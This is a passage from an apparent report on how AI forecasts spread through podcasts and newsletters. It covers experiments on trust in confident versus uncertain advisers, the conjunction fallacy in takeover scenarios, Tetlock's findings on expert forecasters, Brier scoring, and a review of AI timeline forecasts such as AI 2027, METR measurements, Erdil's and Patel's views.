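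Money affects newsletters as well. The free part of Wells's account of the lectures ends after the first evening, just after Christiano has said that people should react immediately. Non-subscribers get the forecast but have to pay to read about the two evenings that explained it, so they see a more frightening selection than subscribers do. This isn't sinister, since a writer has to put the paywall somewhere and the most dramatic material makes the best advertisement.

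Loyalty to a point of view is harder to measure. Both recaps of the Patel interview came from writers who were already alarmed. Häggström had written the week before about shortening his timelines, and said the episode had shortened them further. Mowshowitz, who had criticised David Sacks's argument about Malaysian chips in detail, called Christiano's performance an excellent speech and said its content mattered more than his own commentary. He may have found fewer mistakes in it. But a reader looking for criticism of Christiano's 1 in 3 would have been better served by Erdil on a podcast than by either newsletter.

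Speed made little difference in this case. Häggström and Constantin both published the day after the interview and kept some of Christiano's uncertainty, while Wilkins had a week after the first lecture and got the speaker wrong. It mattered more whether the writer worked from the recording or from somebody else's article.

### The case for long formats

Defenders of long interviews can fairly argue that they leave room for the conditions, ranges and definitions that make up much of a cautious forecast. Those are the first things an editor cuts from a 600-word article. In 99 minutes Christiano could distinguish the arrival of superintelligence from a takeover, and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo could correct their host on the spot. The recordings of the lectures conveyed more of the argument than any of the news reports did, and the worst error of the month came from a news site that rewrote another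 site's article.

The argument is right about what people can learn from a long interview if they want to, but weaker about what most people do learn. Patel's title expresses no more doubt than Gizmodo's headline, and Constantin's short article contained more about Christiano's uncertainty than Patel's title, pull quote and summary combined. An official who reads one good news report may be better informed than one who watches 12 minutes of the interview, and certainly better informed than one who sees a clip.

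Long interviews also help both bold and cautious forecasters. Kokotajlo can use three hours to add caveats and to describe a robot factory. Long formats would favour cautious forecasters only if hosts and audiences spent the extra time on doubt, but Patel's episodes contain a good deal of both doubt and vivid description.

There seems to be no research linking an interview's length or style to the accuracy of the forecasts in it. A simpler experiment, worth doing first, would be to randomly show people the title of Christiano's interview, a 30-second clip, Constantin's article, Mowshowitz's recap or the full interview, and then ask them how likely Christiano thinks a takeover is, by when and on what assumptions. If people who watched the full interview answered no more accurately than people who read the article, the case for long formats would be much weaker.

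## Do audiences trust confident and vivid forecasters more?

People tend to follow a confident adviser when they can't check whether the adviser is right. But they don't seem to mind probabilities and ranges, so cautious forecasters may lose less trust than the argument about podcasts assumes. Vivid stories are a bigger worry, because extra detail can make an event seem more likely even though it makes the whole story less likely. Most of the evidence comes from experiments about shares, sports and strangers' weights, none of which involved listening to podcasts.

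### Confidence and accuracy

In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely several shares were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. In the second and third, the advisers' confidence influenced how knowledgeable they seemed to the students.

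People easily fall for this confidence heuristic because overconfidence shows only over many forecasts. Suppose one adviser gives each of ten shares a 70% chance of rising, another gives each a 95% chance, and seven rise. The second adviser looks better on each of those seven. The first adviser's 70% was about right, but to see that, a client has to remember and count the three shares that didn't rise.

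Yes-or-no questions may exaggerate the effect of confidence. If a share rises, a forecast of 95% was closer to the truth than one of 70%, so an adviser has to sound sure to do well. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that this matters less when the answer is a quantity, because someone can be very sure of a middling number. Many questions about AI timelines have a quantity as their answer.

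In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser then suggested a ten-pound range. Some advisers averaged about 95% confidence and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

Confidence lowered the average credibility score that participants gave to advisers who were wrong, from 2.84 to 2.23. It raised the score for advisers who were right from 3.67 to 4.00.

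The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser was right. Some learned it after every photograph and some never did. Others could buy the information with a ticket from the prize lottery. Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

persuasion = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The average scores were:

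| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The gap in the first row could easily be chance, but the gaps in the other two are statistically significant. Confidence also discouraged people from checking accuracy. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought information about it, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

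Following the confident adviser made some sense, because an adviser who claims a 30% chance of being right is admitting that the advice is probably wrong. Relying on confidence causes trouble when advisers claim more of it than their accuracy justifies and nobody finds out.

Audiences usually can't judge an AI forecaster's accuracy easily, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2030 and checking older forecasts takes effort. Hosts who introduce Daniel Kokotajlo by praising his 2021 blog post save listeners some of that effort, but they have chosen one of his successes.

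Competition can make advisers even more confident. Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments, reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, in which advisers tried to sell their advice, either competing with other sellers or paired with a single customer. The advisers were overconfident in both cases, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even when some advisers were better than others.

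Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a repost of a press report, describes what seems to be the same research. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was before paying, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave more precise answers as the game went on. Buyers did begin to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, free information about accuracy was enough to remove the advantage of confidence, perhaps because each participant had only one adviser rather than several to choose from.

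Buyers who choose an adviser by confidence alone are a bit like listeners who choose a podcast episode by its title. Forecasters also compete for bookings, so a host who likes guests who sound certain could reward overconfidence even if listeners didn't. But hosts can learn much more about a guest than these buyers could about an adviser, and a host who prepares as thoroughly as Dwarkesh Patel has time to find a bad forecast.

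### "Not sure" and "70%"

Listeners may hear uncertainty when a forecaster says the future is uncertain, for example by giving a 70% chance, or when the forecaster sounds personally unsure, as in "it's hard to say". *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two in 11 studies, in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event.

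Participants rated confident advisers above advisers who said they were "not sure", as earlier research would suggest. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was that participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

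Besides measuring how much people liked an adviser, the same researchers tested whether people followed the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) describes 12 studies. In most of them, participants predicted the results of real sports games and then saw another prediction. One group might read that a statistical model expected 45 points in a football game, while another would also read that there was a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the model's, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

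In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the advice, though not every difference was statistically significant. The studies had 17,615 participants in total, making them the largest set of experiments on the question described here. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range makes an adviser more credible to people who know the world is uncertain. It also lets people see whether their own guess is reasonable. Someone who had guessed 80 points, for example, would learn that the guess was well outside the likely range.

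The results are encouraging for cautious forecasters, but the advice usually came from a statistical model, and only two studies used a human adviser. The ranges were also fairly narrow. Readers may react differently to Toby Ord's 80% range for transformative AI, "between 3 and 100 years", than to a 30-point range for a football game.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested trust in published figures. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

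Across four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague statement that the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.55. Ranges barely affected trust in the people behind the number, and the vague statement lowered it slightly. Van der Bles and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,531 readers of a live *BBC News* article. Adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the rate or in the statisticians.

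In the third experiment, a range beside a best estimate didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range on its own did. If forecasts work the same way, Ord should keep more of his audience's trust by saying "my median is 2038, and I'd be surprised if it came within three years" than by giving only the 80% range.

These findings may not apply to forecasts, because the experiments concerned facts that someone could in principle measure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* mentions a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. AI Impacts was more optimistic in a summary of the 2020 paper, concluding that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That is a fair reading for facts, but the evidence on forecasts is mixed, since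 the sports experiments support it and the COVID-19 study counts against it.

Audiences will probably trust a forecaster who says "70%, and here is why" more than one who says "it's hard to say", even when both know equally little. The first forecaster admits a 30% chance of being wrong but sounds competent. By that standard, Paul Christiano's comparison of a 10% risk with a 1% risk shouldn't have lost him much trust, although it was imprecise.

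Cutting filler words and admissions of ignorance from an interview, as the 80,000 Hours team did, removes the kind of uncertainty that audiences dislike and leaves uncertainty expressed as numbers. This probably makes the guest more persuasive without changing the forecast. But "I don't know" is sometimes the honest answer, and a guest who expects to lose trust by saying it has a reason to make up a number.

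Listeners can also have a good reason to prefer a narrower forecast. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) compare a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% with one that it will be between 3% and 12%. The wider range is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may be more useful. They describe a good forecast as a compromise between a single number, which is sure to be wrong, and a range too broad to help anyone. A listener may prefer a forecaster who gives a ten-year range to one who gives a 97-year range because the narrower range is more useful for planning.

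### Why a detailed story seems likelier

A story can't be more likely than any one of its parts. This is the conjunction rule, and for two events A and B it follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The inequality holds because P(B given A) can't exceed 1. By the same argument, P(A and B) can't exceed P(B) either. If a takeover scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the scenario to be an even bet, each step would need a chance of about 87%.

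Tversky and Kahneman found that even people who forecast for a living can miss this. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group, although the first event includes every case of the second. (These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.)

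They argue that an added cause makes the outcome easier to believe. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland, and their high answer raises their estimate of both events happening together. An added cause raises estimates most when it is plausible and people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. In a question about oil, adding a price rise to a fall in American consumption raised the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%, perhaps because people who imagined the fall had already thought of a price rise.

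If that explanation is right, an AI scenario is most persuasive where it supplies a cause that readers hadn't considered. Most readers of *AI 2027* had probably heard that AI might become dangerous, but fewer had thought through how a company's AI could come to do the company's research. Explaining how that could happen would then raise their estimate of a takeover more than repeating the danger would.

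Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Critics have argued that people make this error partly because they misunderstand the wording, and that it disappears when researchers ask for counts instead of probabilities.

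Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of students gave a higher one. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made that mistake. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

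Cheng, Fong and colleagues later ran a preregistered replication with 1,032 people, using Linda and another character, James. The Linda results supported the fallacy, and the study found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording explains it. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reviews the research and describes the fallacy as robust across populations and tasks. One explanation it gives is that people average the probabilities of the parts when they should multiply them. If a takeover seems 10% likely and one of its early steps seems 90% likely, averaging gives 50%, but the probability of both can't be above 10%.

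A host could use the heart-attack results to ask better questions. Before discussing a scenario, the host could ask a guest how many of 100 possible futures include an AI takeover, and then how many include a takeover by the route in the scenario. Listeners who heard both numbers could see that the second must be smaller.

Writers of scenarios can reasonably reply that the story may correct an estimate that was too low. The Istanbul experiment shows that the two groups' averages were inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. Perhaps the first group had forgotten about Poland and underestimated the danger. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

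They add that people who reason from scenarios tend to underestimate events that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose an AI takeover could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 3% chance (an invented figure). The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, although each one alone would sound far-fetched. A sceptic who dismisses AI takeover because one scenario has an implausible step is making this mistake. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of a whole scenario because every step sounds plausible.

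### Hours with a familiar voice

None of these experiments used podcasts or forecasts about AI. Participants usually got a sentence or two of advice from a stranger or a statistical model, and often stood to win money if they were right. A podcast listener hears a guest for hours, introduced by a host whose voice may be very familiar, and usually loses nothing by believing a bad forecast about 2035.

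A parasocial relationship is an audience member's one-sided sense of knowing a performer. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described it in 1956 in radio and television audiences. A listener who feels this attachment to Patel might trust a guest because Patel seems to. The attachment could also make listeners more tolerant of hesitation, because people forgive a friend for thinking aloud. That would fit Renée DiResta and Rachel Kleinfeld's point that audiences now look for sincerity. We can't tell from the advice experiments which effect is stronger, because the participants had no such attachment to the adviser.

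*Modeling Language Usage and Listener Engagement in Podcasts* (Reddy, Yu and colleagues, 2021) offers limited evidence from real podcast listening. The researchers used data on 5,371 shows from Spotify, where they worked. For one episode of each show, they measured the share of first-time listeners who stayed for at least five minutes. They then compared the episodes with the highest and lowest shares among shows of similar popularity.

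The more engaging episodes tended to be longer, with faster speech and a more varied vocabulary. Their language was generally more positive and less negative. Fear-related words were associated with higher engagement only among the most popular shows, a pattern Reddy and colleagues attribute to crime podcasts. This is weak evidence against the idea that frightening forecasts hold an audience, at least outside true crime.

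The evidence on hedging is mixed. "Sort of" and "kind of" were among the phrases that predicted high engagement, while "um" and "but" predicted low engagement, and "but" is hard to avoid when stating a caveat. Reddy and colleagues picked these terms by hand from a longer list and warn that this analysis was small and qualitative. They didn't measure how certain the speakers sounded, and their correlations can't show that word choice caused people to keep listening.

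Style mattered less for popular shows, perhaps because listeners care less about how a well-known creator talks. This could be a sign of attachment to the host, but the study excluded anyone who had heard more than five minutes of another episode of the show, and so left out the regular listeners who would be most attached.

Listeners who stay for five minutes also don't necessarily believe what a guest says. Someone can enjoy a gripping account of an AI takeover and still think it very unlikely. Spotify's data measured attention, not trust as the advice experiments did, so even if vivid forecasters keep more listeners, those listeners may not adopt their forecasts.

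### Engineers and investors

People who build AI may react to confidence differently from most audiences. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence. The result held for financial advice, product performance and sports.

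Engineers at AI companies would probably do well on such a test, although Palmeira and Heath didn't study them. A guest who is 99% sure that AI will automate research by 2029 might therefore impress these engineers less than one who is 60% sure. But reflective people didn't hold high confidence against a forecaster when the situation seemed predictable. An engineer who has watched models improve steadily for years may think AI progress is predictable, and so find the 99% reasonable.

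Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Someone who gives 90% on one question and 40% on another appears to distinguish what they know from what they don't. A careful forecaster has more chances to do this in a long interview than in a short one.

However, an interest in ideas may not protect listeners. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a greater need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, more strongly preferred the overconfident adviser. This seems to conflict with the newer result, but the two studies measured different traits. A person can enjoy three-hour conversations about difficult subjects and still accept the first answer that comes to mind.

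Statistical training gives some protection against vivid stories. When the heart-attack question asked for percentages, 28% of advanced Stanford undergraduates who had taken statistics made the error, compared with 65% of students who had not. But on the Linda problem, training helped only when the question made the overlap between the options obvious. Trained and untrained respondents answered alike when each person saw only one of the overlapping options. Readers normally see a scenario on its own too. An investor who read the Citrini memo saw a detailed story of economic collapse without the bare outcome beside it, much like the forecasters in Istanbul who read about Poland.

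Investors do get quick feedback on many other forecasts, which should help them spot overconfident advisers. But a good record can make people trust forecasts that they can't check. After the five photographs with feedback in Sah and colleagues' first study, participants saw five more, with no feedback and no stated confidence. All the advisers gave correct answers this time, yet participants moved their own answers 84% of the way towards those of advisers who had been right before, and only 54% towards those of advisers who had been wrong. That was sensible because the task hadn't changed, but Citrini's being right about optical parts in 2024 is a much weaker reason to trust its forecast of unemployment in 2028.

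## What guests predicted, and how it has turned out

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked political experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI forecasters. Most of the well-known forecasts on AI podcasts and in newsletters can't be checked yet. Among those that can, the usual mistake was to expect too little progress.

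### Tetlock's political experts

According to the journalist Sharon Begley, Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 pundits. In the book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then scored their calibration and their discrimination, which is high when an expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. An expert who always gives the long-run average can be well calibrated without discriminating.

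Tetlock's experts barely beat someone who gave every outcome a one-third chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts, and Berkeley undergraduates did far worse. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked only hard questions and offered only sensible answers. He argued that because nobody could choose an absurd answer, such as growth of a million per cent, the experts had little chance to show what they knew.

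Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but thinking style did. Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes". The foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, the foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs.

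Begley reports that the more the media celebrated pundits, the less accurate they were. The publisher of Tetlock's book advertises a "perversely inverse relationship" between good judgement and the qualities that the media prize. Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces a less dramatic figure from Tetlock, a correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight. Thinking style therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence (0.28 squared). Suppose half of all experts are balanced thinkers and half are often in the media. With that correlation, 36% of the balanced thinkers would often be in the media, compared with 64% of the others, so producers could still find plenty of balanced thinkers to book.

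Tetlock thought the cause ran in both directions, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek attention. The correlation therefore can't show how much of the skew comes from the people who book guests.

These results may not carry over to AI. On Tetlock's questions, simply assuming that recent trends would continue worked better than asking the experts. Recent trends in AI are steep, so the same assumption produces forecasts that sound extreme. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland reached their early dates partly by extending a trend line. A forecaster whose one big idea is that more computing power keeps producing better models is a hedgehog, but has done well so far. Tetlock's hedgehogs also said that history was on their side in the long run. Their views conflicted so much that most of them had to be wrong, but we can't infer from this which AI forecasters are wrong.

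The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. A listener who averages the forecasts of several bold guests may therefore do quite well if the guests have different big ideas, but averaging wouldn't help if they all had the same one.

Tetlock also asked experts to split a question into detailed scenarios. For the question of whether Canada would break up, the scenarios combined different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities experts gave should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58, and the foxes did worst, at 2.09. Open-minded people who find every scenario in a vivid story plausible can end up giving probabilities that can't all be right.

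### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the event's own uncertainty, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for giving the event the wrong probability.

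If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 90% gets an average score of 0.25 and a forecast of 60% gets 0.22, where lower is better. The cautious forecast does better only because it is closer to the true chance, since the score penalises excessive confidence rather than confidence itself. The two forecasts would tie if the true chance were 75%, and above that the more confident one would do better.

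On a single event, though, the worse forecaster will probably look better. An event with a 70% chance usually happens, and when it does, a forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01, while a forecast of 60% has one of 0.16. Over ten such independent events, someone who always says 90% still has a 38% chance of scoring better than someone who always says 60%. Over 100 events, the chance falls to about 11%.

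Philip Tetlock recalled in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 American election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. She lost, so the first group scored 0.49 and the second between 0.90 and 0.96, where lower is better. If she had won, the overconfident experts would have scored better.

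This is also why one famous correct prediction is weak evidence that a forecaster is reliable. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but that their "batting averages" were clearly worse than the foxes'. A host who introduces a guest by citing one remarkable prediction is citing a kind of success that is more common among hedgehogs.

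### How fast AI has improved

Judging AI forecasts requires some agreement about how far AI has come. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides probably the best single measure. The researchers work at METR, which times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had risen to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

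AI is weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Forecasters disagree most about whether AI will soon take over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many of them to bring their dates forward that month. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it used to be, but said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.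 Outsiders who use the estimate are therefore relying on METR's judgement.

### People who gave early dates

Kokotajlo's reputation began with his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". In April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the post's publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander had just worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so this is a colleague's assessment. The forecast is still impressive, since the post came out more than a year before ChatGPT.

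*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is harder to judge. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. They therefore thought this had less than a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027, so if it doesn't, their forecast won't have failed outright.

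AI Futures Project has graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the measurable developments happened at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The group expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, although a phrase such as "AIs function more like employees" leaves the grader a lot of freedom.

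The AI Futures Project published its numbers in a spreadsheet and admitted that one of its original graphs contained an error. Progress as measured by METR was at 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected one. Few podcast guests give critics this much information. But forecasters who grade themselves also choose which categories to average, and the project's overall figure would have been 75% or 84% under other methods it considered.

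The authors moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

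Five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

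If METR is right, AI sped up research sooner than some of the boldest forecasters had expected. But METR's measurement is very uncertain, and a model had put the chance of this happening at only 4%, so the measurement could be wrong. The length of software tasks that AI can complete points the other way. A central version of the *AI 2027* forecast had AI completing three-week tasks (about 120 working hours) 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is much shorter, even though it requires success only half the time. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and tested only public models.

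Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects powerful AI soon, thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought people should have made most of the November changes months earlier.

Other early dates come from people who work at AI companies. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that reliable agents would be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026, including finding receipts and emailing people for invoices. That deadline is less than four weeks away. In May 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was a 60% or higher chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor, with no people involved, by the end of 2028. He called this a "reluctant" view.

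### People who gave late dates

The best-known podcast forecast of a late arrival for AGI came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told Patel in October 2025 that it was about ten years away. The blog post *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) quotes the transcript, in which he said that he had watched people make predictions for about 15 years, that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

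The episode's title, "AGI is still a decade away", presented a feeling as a fact, so titles can evidently remove the doubt from late forecasts as well as early ones. Part of the apparent disagreement also came from different meanings of "agent". Willison (2025), a programmer who had accepted the day before that 2025 was "the year of agents", noticed that Karpathy used the word differently, to mean an AI that a company could employ much like an intern.

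Ege Erdil gave later dates and explained them in more detail. On Epoch AI's podcast in 2025, he told Matthew Barnett that he expected it to take about 30 years for AI to be able to do any job that people can do remotely, and about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year. Barnett expected growth to pass that rate in 10 to 15 years, and noted that Dario Amodei's dates were about a third as far away as his own.

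Erdil argued that people overrate difficult-looking skills. Human chess players differ so much in skill that computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power to get from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. He took this to mean that evolution had never optimised people for chess. Almost everyone can follow a plan and adapt when it fails, which suggests that evolution did optimise people for that and that it may therefore be hard for machines. He gave the example of Claude, which took about 72 hours to escape a cave early in a Pokémon game, despite having been trained on countless guides to the game.

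He also listed his own mistakes. In November 2023 he had expected AI to take perhaps twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in 2025. He had also thought the leading labs might take ten years to earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year. By the end of 2025, three AI companies had combined annualized revenue above $30 billion.

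Barnett then asked whether any of Erdil's recent updates had been towards later dates. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who could would revise now. Erdil answered that he hadn't updated often enough to see a bias. He has since updated his estimate, which was 40 years in 2023 (about 2063), about 2055 in 2025, and 2040 by the time of his debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's show. The definitions may not match exactly, but his date has moved about 23 years earlier in three years. And since he now expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027, the Pokémon example no longer helps his case much.

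### How Patel changed his mind

The host also changed his own forecast. In June 2025, Patel (2025) published the essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". He had spent over 100 hours trying to get AI models to help make his podcast, and rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. His main complaint was that they don't learn from experience. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

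He doubted Douglas and Bricken's forecast about taxes for three reasons. An AI has to work for a couple of hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows training. There is little data on how people use computers, and even ideas that look simple in hindsight can take years to get working. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

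Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed. He expected something like the taxes milestone at about the same time, and his median date for AI that learns on the job was the end of 2028. Patel was forecasting "a pretty wild world within a relatively short amount of time", though a reader who saw only the title might have counted him as a sceptic.

That summer Patel was himself a guest on the Limitless Podcast, where he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" (Patel, 2025). He says that in early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away.

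On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. AI's results in mathematics had impressed him most. He accepted Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking deep new questions, but replied that AI had solved a famous open problem without that ability. He argued that mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mainly want training methods that work, so trying thousands of ideas is more useful to the companies.

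To his credit, he explained what had changed his mind, and foxes change their minds more readily. But he isn't an additional independent forecaster, because he thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay, and he relied on the same METR assessment as Lifland's team.

### Where the forecasts stand

Two of the newsletter forecasts in the table came from people who took AI seriously but still underestimated its progress. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that those figures were too low. On 14 January, a forecaster who works at METR made predictions for software engineering in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), they already looked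 "much too conservative" the following month.

| Date | Forecaster and outlet | Forecast | Stated chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Kokotajlo, blog | A year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 | None | Broadly right, according to Alexander |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, essay and Dwarkesh Podcast | AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" | Open |
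| March 2025 | Todd, newsletter | AI's abilities at the end of 2026 | None | Too slow |
| 2025 | Erdil, Epoch AI's podcast | AI can do any remote job in about 30 years | About 50% | Open, and he now gives 2040 for full automation |
| 2025 | Barnett, Epoch AI's podcast | Growth above 5% a year in 10 to 15 years | About 50% | Open |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and others, *AI 2027* | Superintelligence during 2027 | Most likely year, but under 50% by then | Open, though the 2025 figures were too fast |
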